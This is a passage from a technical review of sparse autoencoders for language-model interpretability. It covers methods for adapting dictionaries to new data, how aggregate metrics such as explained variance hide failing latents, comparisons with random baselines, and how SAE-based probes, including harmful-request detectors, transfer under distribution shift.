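The columns of $U_{\text{dec}}$ and $U_{\text{new}}$ are the $r$ main directions of the dictionary and of the new data. The product $U_{\text{dec}}^\top W_{\text{dec}}$ gives each decoder direction's coordinates along the dictionary's $r$ main directions and discards the rest. $T$ is a rotation (or reflection) of these coordinates, chosen to keep the result as close as possible to the original dictionary, and $U_{\text{new}}$ places them in the new subspace. In the two-dimensional example with a rotation of 30°, the decoder direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ keeps only its horizontal coordinate and becomes $0.8 \times (0.87, 0.5)$. A vertical decoder direction would become zero.

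The second step adjusts the decoder to reconstruct the new activations from the latent values that the old encoder gives:

$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - W z_i - b \rVert_2^2 + \beta_1 \lVert (I - P_{\text{new}})\, W \rVert_F^2 + \beta_2 \lVert W - \widetilde{W} \rVert_F^2$$

The second term penalizes decoder directions that leave the new active subspace, and the third keeps them near the result of the first step. The combined objective has an exact solution, so it doesn't require gradual training. One adaptation took 0.5 seconds on GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds on Pythia-1.4B, not counting the search for good settings.

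The second step doesn't correct latents that don't fire in the small sample, so they keep their directions from the first step. With the $r$ of 4 chosen for GPT-2 transcoders on financial filings, the decoder directions of all these latents lie in a four-dimensional space, whatever the latents represented before.

### Results on three models

To measure how much a prediction depends on the most important latents, Lim and colleagues use normalized comprehensiveness (nComp):

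$$\text{nComp} = \frac{\ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{-32}}{\lvert \ell_{\text{all}} - \ell_{\text{none}} \rvert}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{all}}$ is the model's score for the target token when the full reconstruction replaces the activation, $\ell_{-32}$ is the score after removing the top 32 latents, and $\ell_{\text{none}}$ is the score with every latent set to zero. A second metric, nAOPC, averages the same ratio over removals of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 latents. Lim and colleagues treat higher values of both metrics as better, and also report the absolute value of ΔCE.

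They compared GAE with the unchanged SAE and several methods that train on more data. Fine-tuning continues the old SAE's training on 5 million tokens of the new data, and retraining starts afresh on 100 million. SAE Boost, from Koriagin and colleagues, adds a second SAE for the errors of the first. The method that Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, propose trains an SAE on text that the language model generates itself. The nComp scores for SAEs were:

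| Method | GPT-2: web | GPT-2: filings | GPT-2: HaluEval | Pythia: web | Pythia: filings | Pythia: HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.796 | 0.667 | 1.134 | 1.536 | 1.690 | 1.425 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.802 | 0.687 | 1.155 | 1.618 | 1.832 | 1.880 |
| Retraining | 0.856 | 0.797 | 1.276 | 1.681 | 1.848 | 1.855 |
| SAE Boost | 0.786 | 0.650 | 1.243 | 1.451 | 1.598 | 1.830 |
| FaithfulSAE | 0.760 | 0.683 | 1.082 | 1.642 | 1.769 | 1.678 |
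| GAE | 0.871 | 0.809 | 1.303 | 1.677 | 1.946 | 1.885 |

GAE has the best score in five of the six columns and the lowest ΔCE in all six. On transcoders, it has the best nComp throughout, often by a wider margin. It matches methods that need thousands of times more data. However, its lead over retraining is small on GPT-2, and all evaluations used one random seed.

The test on Llama 3.1 8B used a public SAE with 131,072 latents and covered only HaluEval. nComp rose from 0.789 to 0.794, compared with 0.791 for fine-tuning and 0.790 for SAE Boost. nAOPC rose from 0.572 to 0.597, and ΔCE fell from 0.065 to 0.060. The gains are small, but the adaptation took about 30 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost five and a half hours.

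Lim and colleagues chose GAE's settings separately for each dataset, using nComp and ΔCE on held-out examples of the new data. The final tests use different examples but the same two measures, so they may favour GAE. ΔCE is also unstable. In one test, ΔCE rose from 0.0014 to 0.0121 when the number of activation vectors doubled, then fell to 0.0018 when the number doubled again.

It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting a distribution shift. Three of the four combinations of model and dictionary were also scored on unseen text from the training corpus. In seven of nine comparisons, the unchanged dictionary had a higher nComp on the new data than on this familiar text. Scores on different texts aren't strictly comparable, but these give little sign that the shift harmed the dictionary. GAE also improved the scores on the familiar text, for example from 1.438 to 1.508 for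 the Pythia SAE. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between any two samples, but refitting a decoder may also raise these scores whether or not the data have shifted.

A higher nComp is not always evidence of a more faithful decomposition. An nComp of 1.9 means that removing 32 latents lowers the target's score by almost twice as much as removing all of them, so the remaining latents must strongly reduce that score. Because the test removes latents from the reconstruction, it doesn't show that the original model relies on the same concepts.

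### Closing the gap is not enough

Lim and colleagues also tested the two steps separately, using the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval:

| Version | Faithfulness gap | nComp | ΔCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | not given |
| Refitting only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

Rotation alone closes the gap completely, but nComp falls from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone achieves half of the total improvement in nComp while leaving most of the gap open. The gap is therefore a poor measure of success on its own, though starting from the rotated dictionary seems to help the refit. The result doesn't carry over to every dictionary. For the GPT-2 SAEs, the settings search selected rotation without refitting on all three datasets, and the GPT-2 scores for GAE in the earlier table come from that version.

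In a case study of how the method changes individual latents, Lim and colleagues examined three latents on a prompt that leads the GPT-2 transcoder to "American". They calculated how much each latent directly raises the score of a given word, which is the latent's value times the dot product of its decoder direction and the word's output vector. For each latent, they subtracted the average for 10 unrelated words from the average for 20 nationality words, then added up the three results. With the old decoder the total was −0.55, so together the latents favoured the unrelated words. With the new decoder it was +1.39, so they favoured the nationality words, although they fired exactly as strongly as before.

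The researchers chose those three latents by their effect under GAE, which makes a large improvement more likely. In a fairer test, they chose latents using the old decoder and separate text, and the average for nationality latents rose only from 1.31 to 1.39. The changes for first names and professions were similar. The sign of a latent's effect stayed the same in 93–96% of cases, so a reversal like the one for "American" is unusual.

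### What a frozen encoder cannot repair

GAE keeps the encoder unchanged, so every latent fires on exactly the same inputs as before. A silent latent has $z_i = 0$, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction, however well its new decoder direction $d_i$ fits. A latent that fires spuriously still does so. Each latent's recall and precision stay the same as long as its label does.

Refitting can make a label misleading in a new way. On a baking site, the chess latent fires on "chess pie". The refit doesn't use the labels, and it lowers the reconstruction error by turning the latent's decoder direction towards desserts. The latent would then add "dessert" to the reconstruction while still labelled "chess", which would mislead anyone who reads the label. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the activations fixed doesn't guarantee the same meaning, and list encoder adaptation as future work.

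### Adding latents for the new domain

SAE Boost addresses the lack of suitable latents by freezing the old SAE, computing its error $e = x - \hat{x}$ on text from the new domain, and training a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct that error. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two SAEs' outputs. The second SAE has no decoder constant, so it contributes nothing unless one of its latents fires.

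Koriagin and colleagues gave the second SAE 1,024 latents, about five of which fire on each token, and trained it on a billion tokens per domain. Explained variance rose from 0.46 to 0.73 on Russian, from 0.35 to 0.70 on Japanese and from 0.57 to 0.72 on chemistry. It changed by less than 1% on general text. One of the new latents represents oxygen in chemical contexts. The three latents closest to it in the old SAE represent numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

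Fine-tuning the whole SAE on the UN debates raised explained variance further, to 0.85, but reduced it on general text from 0.72 to 0.52. Adding 1,024 latents to the old SAE and training only those worked about as well as boosting. It did slightly better on chemistry and Russian, but used a few more active latents and did slightly worse on general text.

Old labels still apply after boosting because the old latents fire on the same inputs and write the same directions, but this also means the old latents fail in the same ways. If an old latent misses its concept on some inputs, the concept's direction remains in the reconstruction error, and a new latent may learn to fire on those inputs. The concept then has two latents, and someone who monitors only the old one will still miss those cases. If an old latent fires spuriously, a new one might learn to cancel its output, which would improve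 the reconstruction, but the old latent would still fire.

The method also needs a lot of text. Second SAEs trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and this effect became negligible only above about 200 million tokens. Lim and colleagues used 100 million in their comparison, so too little training may partly explain SAE Boost's weak scores on some of their datasets.

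### Choosing better training data

Other researchers change the text that the SAE learns from. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tune a general SAE on a narrow subject. For physics, they started with only 9,200 tokens and used a retrieval model to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in a general web corpus. Retrieval by meaning worked better than retrieval by keywords, especially when they tested the SAE on physics questions in a different format. Training repeatedly on the original 9,200 tokens improved results on similar text but worsened them on the new format.

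They also propose a loss that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples, which are often those with rare concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t\,\mathcal{L}(x_i)}\right)$$

If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2. With $t = 1$ this formula gives 3.7, and as $t$ grows the result approaches 5. Muhamed and colleagues describe the effect as trading precision for recall, so a latent would miss fewer rare cases but fire wrongly more often. Such a latent is more suitable for screening than as evidence about a single text.

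One application used SAEs to remove gender information from a professor-or-nurse classifier trained only on male professors and female nurses. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 12.5% higher with specialized SAEs. However, the method for choosing which latents to remove used balanced data, which a real user might not have.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) describes SAEs trained only on medical text. They reconstructed medical activations better than broad SAEs did, and their latents corresponded more closely to clinical concepts. A linear model could also predict less of the remaining error, which suggests that fewer medical concepts were missing from the dictionary. (SAEs trained on chat data to detect harmful intent follow the same approach.)

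Cho and colleagues are instead concerned that an SAE's training text may contain material the language model itself doesn't represent well. The SAE could then learn latents that reflect the dataset rather than the model. To avoid this, they have the model generate the training text, about 100 million tokens, from only the marker that begins a document.

One test for spurious latents counts those that fire on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own generated text had a lower share of these latents than SAEs trained on web text. The test identifies latents that fire on almost anything, but it would miss a chess latent that misfires only on text about pie. Training on self-generated text also prepares an SAE poorly for a specialized domain, unless the model often writes about that domain.

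Training a new SAE also means losing the old labels, even when the data stay the same. Cho and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They found that 52–54% of latents had a close match in the other SAE for GPT-2, but only 9–11% did for Llama 3.1 8B, whichever dataset they used. Latents were more stable with self-generated text than with instruction data, but in four of five models they were less stable than with either web dataset.

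The repairs therefore differ in which failures they can fix and how much labelling they preserve:

| Repair | No suitable latent | Silent latent | Spurious firing | Data | Old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | Not fixed; existing latents may cover part of the concept | Not fixed | Not fixed | About 2,000 activation vectors | Firing is unchanged, but the decoder direction may no longer match |
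| SAE Boost | Adds latents | A new latent may fire instead | Not fixed | At least 200 million tokens | Kept |
| Fine-tuning on retrieved text | Can change latents to fit | May improve | May improve or get worse | A small sample and about 14 million retrieved tokens | Need checking |
| New SAE for one domain | Learns new latents | May improve | May improve | A large collection from that domain | Lost |
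| FaithfulSAE | Only for subjects the model writes about | Unknown | Fewer latents that fire on random text | 100–150 million generated tokens | Lost |

The entries marked "may" are inferences from how each method works, because none of these studies measured the recall and precision of labelled latents on new data before and after the repair. Fixing a latent that fails to fire on its concept requires changing the encoder, as fine-tuning does, or as rank stabilization does for paraphrases. The latent's label then needs checking against new examples, which could also be used to train a linear probe for the concept.

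## Why aggregate scores can miss these failures

Most repair studies judged SAEs by averages such as explained variance and ΔCE. A latent can fail completely on new data without noticeably changing either.

### One rare latent in an average

Suppose a latent should fire on one token in 100,000, and that it explains 5% of the variance on those tokens. If it goes silent on all of them, the unexplained share of the variance rises, averaged over all tokens, by

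$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} = 0.0000005$$

Meanwhile, the latent's recall falls from 1 to 0. The calculation assumes that activations vary as much on these tokens as on others. When Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained the same SAE three times with different random seeds in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, its explained variance had a standard deviation of 0.001. About 2,000 latents like this one would have to fail to lower the average explained variance by that much.

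The other averages also barely change. If losing the latent raised the language model's loss by 0.5 on each affected token, ΔCE would rise by 0.000005. If the latent instead fired wrongly on one token in 10,000, its precision would be 9%, but L0 would rise by only 0.0001. Even if a shift to medical notes made the concept more common, at one token in 1,000, a silent latent would add only 0.00005 to the unexplained share.

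### How the loss stays hidden

These figures assume that nothing replaces the silent latent, but other latents often do, because different combinations of latents can approximate the same vector. If other latents recover four fifths of what the silent latent used to contribute, the increase shrinks to 0.0000001, and with absorption it can be zero.

L0 is even less informative for a TopK SAE, because the number of selected latents is always $k$, regardless of which ones they are. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the fixed count as a limitation of their TopK SAEs. Under other sparsity rules L0 can change, but missed and spurious activations offset each other. A latent that misses 100 tokens and fires wrongly on 100 others does not change the average L0.

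Common concepts also dominate the average. A concept's contribution to the total variance is roughly its frequency times its average squared strength, so representing a common concept well improves the average far more than representing a rare one well. This is one reason averages can improve while rare latents get worse, as happened when Huang and colleagues increased the active budget.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

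Korznikov and colleagues tested how well SAEs can reconstruct activations without learning the correct directions. They built 100-dimensional synthetic activations from 3,200 known concepts, which occurred independently, with about 20 present at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and the right L0, which nobody can arrange for a language model.

In the more realistic version, the most common concept occurred in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, while TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

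Much of this result follows from how often each concept occurs. With this distribution, the most common 7–9% of concepts account for roughly 50–59% of the variance, and the rarest half account for less than 1%. An SAE could miss the rarest 1,600 of the 3,200 concepts and lose almost no explained variance.

Differences in frequency can't fully explain this. In a second version, where every concept was equally common, the same three designs still explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. Only three of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent of the BatchTopK SAE, so its latents must have reconstructed the activations by combining directions that did not correspond to individual concepts.

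In this second version, TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the stricter limit on active latents, but the gap is surprisingly large for two designs as similar as TopK and BatchTopK. Their training settings may partly explain it. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs trained by Korznikov and colleagues matched the true directions poorly, with average cosine similarities of 0.32 and 0.31 at an L0 of 20. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained these designs, both detected concepts well, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.86. Cosine similarity and F1 measure different things, but the designs alone probably don't explain both results.

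Explained variance did not reveal the poor recovery, whatever its cause. On the same benchmark, a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 100$ and a TopK SAE with $k = 20$ explained almost the same share of the variance (0.891 and 0.897), but their average cosine similarities were 0.49 and 0.64.

### Random dictionaries on real activations

Language models have no list of true concepts to check an SAE against, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first has fixed, random decoder directions. The second lets them move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The third has fixed, random encoder directions and learns only the cutoffs and the decoder. If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has learned the model's concepts, all three should do much worse than a fully trained SAE.

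The main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on 500 million tokens of Gemma 2 2B activations. For BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

| Version | Explained variance | Classification from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
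| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The editing test replaces latent values for one word with those for another. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French. The test score averages how well edits change the intended fact and how well they leave other facts alone. The automatic interpretability score was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE whose decoder was kept near its random initialization. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

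Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the baselines are as good as the trained SAEs.

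The editing test, too, can hardly separate good dictionaries from random ones where no dictionary does much better than leaving the model unchanged. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, because it leaves every other fact alone. At the later Gemma layer and in Llama 3 8B, all versions, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

The second version is also less random than it sounds. A decoder direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of 0.02. Both versions with a restricted decoder also train their encoders freely, and the encoder determines when a latent fires. These latents can therefore learn to fire on a real pattern in the text, so a high interpretability score for them isn't necessarily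 a mistake.

The random encoder is therefore the most relevant comparison for missed and spurious firing. Training could not change what its latents respond to, yet the best single latent classified a concept with an accuracy of 0.638, compared with 0.721 after full training. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance, so a high score for the best latent is little evidence about the others.

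No direct reply to these results seems to have been published by October 2026. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict on SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports a related problem. SAEs trained on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, often had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

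### The same scores from different latents

Two SAEs can have the same scores but different latents if many dictionaries reconstruct equally well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues found this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) when they varied the amount of training data. They trained four SAE designs on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens.

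Reconstruction levelled off early in training. In one ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the score for preserving the model's predictions was 0.993 after 5 million training tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. Classification from a single latent also changed little in most cases. Other scores, including absorption, interpretability and causal editing, rose and fell with no consistent trend, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better.

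To compare the latents themselves, Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent of the smaller run with one in the 500-million-token SAE. They did this once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions, each time choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. A latent has a counterpart if it has the same partner in both pairings. A latent with a counterpart counts as reproduced if both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

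| Training tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: reproduced | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A latent and its counterpart can fire on unrelated text. In one pair with medium similarity, the latent from the smaller run fires on medical words such as "cancer", while its counterpart fires on mathematical expressions and code.

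Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, with enough data, an SAE trained on a random sample will find the same latents as one trained on everything. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that only one set of directions achieves it. Latents can compensate for one another, which is a reason to doubt that there is only one such set.

The low shares are harder to interpret without knowing how closely two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree. Cho and colleagues found few matches between SAEs for Llama that differed only in their starting weights, so 100% agreement is not a realistic expectation. The shares may even be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index number, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights.

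Appearing in both SAEs doesn't make a latent reliable, since it can fail the same way in each, and a latent found in only one can still be a good detector. The result mainly means that a finding about one latent needs its own evidence, because another SAE with similar average scores may not contain that latent.

### What a good score rules out

Aggregate scores do reveal large shifts. Koriagin and colleagues' SAE explained only about half as much of the variance on Japanese text as on English web pages. The score can also fall when the mismatch comes from the training data. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on 5 million activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible. These activations were 29% larger on average than ordinary ones. The ReLU SAE mentioned above had a prediction score of 0.985 when trained on them, compared with 0.993 when trained on a random sample of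 the same size. The automatic interpretability score, however, was higher for the unusual selection in 79% of comparisons.

A good reconstruction score also rules out a random dictionary. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings, vectors that summarize satellite images. On the AlphaEarth dataset, a trained SAE with 16 active latents left 2.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 22% for an SAE with a frozen random decoder. On the Tessera dataset, the figures were 8.4% and 47%.

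A test of how specific the latents are could not distinguish trained SAEs from SAEs with a random decoder. On AlphaEarth, 88% of the trained latents and 89% of those with a random decoder matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland. The results are this close because the latents are sparse. Even a latent that fires only within one class of land cover must fire on at least 30% of that class to count as a match. The average latent fires on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most latents match nothing, whatever they have learned.

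A good score can give some assurance about common latents with large effects, but almost none about rare ones. For example, if the unexplained share of variance on new data has risen by less than 0.001, no latent that explained 5% of the variance on more than 2% of tokens can have gone silent, unless other latents compensated or the reconstruction improved elsewhere.

### What to report beside the averages

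Some additional measurements would make these failures visible:

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Recall and precision of each important latent on the new data | Silent latents and spurious firing | Labelled examples or a probe |
| Sensitivity by firing rate | Unreliable rare latents | New texts or paraphrases |
| Reconstruction error by domain | Subjects the dictionary covers poorly | Text sorted by domain |
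| Error along a concept's probe direction | Whether other latents still carry the concept | A probe that works on the new data |
| The same scores for random baselines | Tests that any sparse code would pass | Extra training runs |

Per-latent recall is the most direct of these, but a random sample is a poor way to measure it because a million tokens contain only about ten instances of a concept that occurs once per 100,000 tokens. A better method is to find instances without using the latent, then check whether it fires on them. With 100 instances and a true recall of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points. A much smaller set is enough to detect a complete failure. If a latent fires on none of 30 independent instances, its recall is probably below 10%.

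Sensitivity needs separate figures for common and rare latents, since an average over all firings mostly reflects the latents that fire most often. Similarly, an average reconstruction error can hide poor reconstruction in a domain that makes up little of the test set. Suppose 1% of a test set is Japanese and the rest is English web text. With Koriagin and colleagues' figures, the unexplained share would be 0.65 for the Japanese text and 0.280 for the English text, but about 0.284 for the whole set.

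When a latent is silent, the reconstruction error along a probe direction shows whether other latents supply the concept's direction, as in absorption, or the reconstruction lacks it.

To evaluate a new design, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three random baselines on the same data with the same settings, using several seeds where possible, and comparing each score separately. This would show which scores are worth considering, but it would not measure missed firing.

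### Whether firing patterns can signal a shift

Labelled examples for new data are often scarce, so an automatic warning would be useful. The simplest compares how often each latent fires on the training text and on the new text. This requires a lot of data for latents that rarely fire, because they often go long stretches without firing by chance.

Methods that use all the latents together are more developed for image classifiers. Karmacharya and colleagues train TopK SAEs on several layers of a classifier and store the average latent values for each class. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between its latent values and the average for its predicted class. A low similarity suggests that the image differs from the training data.

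On a vision transformer, this method was better on average than seven existing ones at recognizing images of unfamiliar kinds. With its cutoff set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted an average of 26% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 34% for the next best method. But that rate varied widely between datasets, from 3.5% for images of handwritten digits to 84% for SSB-Hard, a set of new classes that resemble the familiar ones. On a second classifier, the method's advantage over the best alternative nearly disappeared.

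*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) found that unfamiliar images activated the latents typical of the class the model predicted, but more weakly and less selectively than genuine members of that class did. Some of these activations may be correct, since an image of an unfamiliar plant can include a familiar kind of pot. A detector based on this pattern missed 41% of unfamiliar images on one vision transformer, compared with 43% for the next best method. On another, it missed 44%, while an older method missed 41%.

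Neither study's main comparison includes an untrained sparse code, so their results don't show that learned concepts are responsible. Benson and colleagues did include one. They fitted a linear model to predict tree canopy height in some regions, applied it to others, and checked whether its errors were larger on pixels far from the training pixels. Distance between SAE codes predicted the errors better than distance between the original embeddings in 77 of 88 tests on AlphaEarth and 75 of 88 on Tessera.

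On AlphaEarth, an untrained random sparse code of the same size and sparsity helped as much as the trained SAE. On Tessera, the random code raised the rank correlation between distance and error by 0.07, compared with 0.21 for the trained SAE. When the task was to predict elevation, the SAE did not help on either dataset. Sparse codes can therefore provide a useful warning even if no latent represents a meaningful concept.

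Detectors that flag unfamiliar inputs aren't designed to find failing latents. A latent for Korean poetry should start firing when Korean poems arrive, so a change in its firing rate can be correct. A silent latent can produce no change at all. If it rarely fired on the training text and misses its concept in the new text, its activations look the same as if the concept were absent. An alarm is a good reason to collect examples from the new data and measure recall, but latents can also fail without triggering one.

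## Detectors built on latents when the inputs change

People can use a few of an SAE's latents to build a detector, for example for harmful requests. They choose the latents with labelled data from one source and then apply the detector to data from others, so the latents need good recall and precision on both. Several studies have compared such detectors with linear probes that don't use an SAE, and the probes have usually performed better.

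### Sparse and dense probes

Researchers call an ordinary linear probe, which reads the whole activation vector, a dense probe, and a linear classifier on a few latents a sparse probe. The score of a sparse probe is

$$s_{\text{sparse}}(x) = \sum_{i \in I} v_i z_i + c$$

Here $I$ is a small set of latents and $v_i$ is the weight of latent $i$. Researchers usually choose the set by comparing each latent's average value on training examples with and without the concept, then keeping the latents with the largest differences.

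There was a good reason to expect sparse probes to transfer better. In a 2025 account of their own tests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish three things that a probe can learn:

- noise, which is specific to the training examples;
- spurious correlations, which also hold for new examples from the same source but not elsewhere;
- the true signal, which holds everywhere.

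Enough data keeps a probe from fitting noise, but the probe can still rely on spurious correlations. A dense probe on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights, so it can combine many faint cues from punctuation or formatting. A sparse probe uses only a few latents. If latents represent the model's real concepts, those few should be the important ones.

This reasoning assumes that latents fire on new inputs for the same reasons as on the training data. A small change in the activation can silence a latent, but it changes a dense probe's score only slightly because the probe has no cutoff between the activation and the score.

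Most of these studies report AUROC (AUC for short), the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

### Harmful requests with new jailbreaks

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. Some of the prompts included a jailbreak, which is text designed to get past a model's safeguards. Others contained a harmful request inside a harmless one, such as a question about how many words it has. The shifted test set changed all the ingredients:

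| | Training and ordinary test data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including two role-play prompts | Two others |
| Harmless uses of a harmful text | Count its words, or skip it in a list of instructions | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms for its key words |
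| Number of examples | 4,046 for training, 1,014 for testing | 3,850 |

The dense probe, on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUC of 1.0 on the ordinary test data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. No single latent could fit even the training set. Sparse probes with five or more latents closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and with about 20 latents the sparse probe was nearly perfect on the ordinary test data. It did distinctly worse on the shifted data, where the team had expected it to hold up better than the dense probe.

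The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on general text, so they might have lacked concepts specific to chat. Fine-tuning them on conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe. Neither training new SAEs only on conversations nor adding the probe's training prompts to the training data worked any better.

To find out whether the SAE loses relevant information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on its reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Compared with probes on the original activations, AUC fell by:

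| SAE | Ordinary test data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On the shifted data, the probe on the original SAE's reconstruction ranks about one pair in 20 wrongly, compared with one in 1,000 for the dense probe. This loss is almost invisible on the ordinary test data. Fine-tuning recovered only about a fifth of the loss, so the larger gain for sparse probes probably came from latents that matched the concept better, not from more information in the reconstruction.

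The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SAE. Early on, a latent for question marks separated the two training sources very well, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They used such findings to remove spurious differences from the data before the final tests. Without this cleaning, the dense probe might have learned the same cues and transferred less well. The dense probe also left no room for improvement, so an SAE could at best have matched it on this task.

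### Other languages and altered names

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two kinds of probe on 113 classification tasks. For eight of the tasks, they also tested the probes on 300 examples that differed from the training data:

- Three tasks ask whether a text contains a phrase such as "living room", and the test texts were in another language.
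- Three ask about historical figures, for instance whether a person was a politician. The tests altered the form of the names or used cartoon characters.
- Two ask about grammar and logical entailment, and the tests came from existing, more extreme versions of the same tasks.

Dense probes generalized better overall. The sparse probes used an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of 114, because labels for its latents were available. SAEs with a higher L0 had given better probes in the team's other tests, so this choice may have weakened the sparse probes. But sparse probes also had no consistent advantage when data was scarce, classes were imbalanced or labels were wrong.

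Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations for the poor transfer. The sparse probes might use latents for spurious cues, or they might use relevant latents that stop working on the new data. To test the first, they had OpenAI's o1 rank the eight best latents for a task by the relevance of their automatic labels, then dropped the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for entailment. Pruning did not help with the politicians task, which seems to need all eight latents.

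These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. For "living room", where the shifted texts were in French, the eight latents scored as follows, in o1's order of relevance:

| Latent's automatic label (shortened) | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
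| Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Places and attractions | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers and dates | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Technical terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The average AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.56. If the 300 test examples are split evenly, the standard error is about 0.03, so four of the eight latents do no better than chance in French. The latent for technical terms looks like a spurious cue, because it works well in English and fails completely in French. But the most relevant latent also loses most of its predictive value. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, this latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and it didn't fire at all on the French one.

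They conclude that relevant latents failing to generalize is a bigger problem than spurious ones. The evidence for this latent is good, but whether its silence is an error depends on how the latent is labeled. If it stands for the English phrase, it should not fire on the French one, and the mistake was using it to detect living rooms. The pruning test was also limited to latents that had done well on English text, so another latent in the dictionary might have worked in both languages.

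### Answerable and unanswerable questions

A translated phrase keeps its meaning, but some concepts take a different form in each setting. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether a model can tell that a question is answerable from what it has been told or already knows. They chose latents and trained probes on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, in which a question follows a short passage, and tested them on four other datasets:

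- IDK has questions in a similar style.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- Equation asks for a result such as $n/v$ and either gives both values or leaves one out.
- Celebrity asks for the age of a well-known actor or of a person with an invented name.

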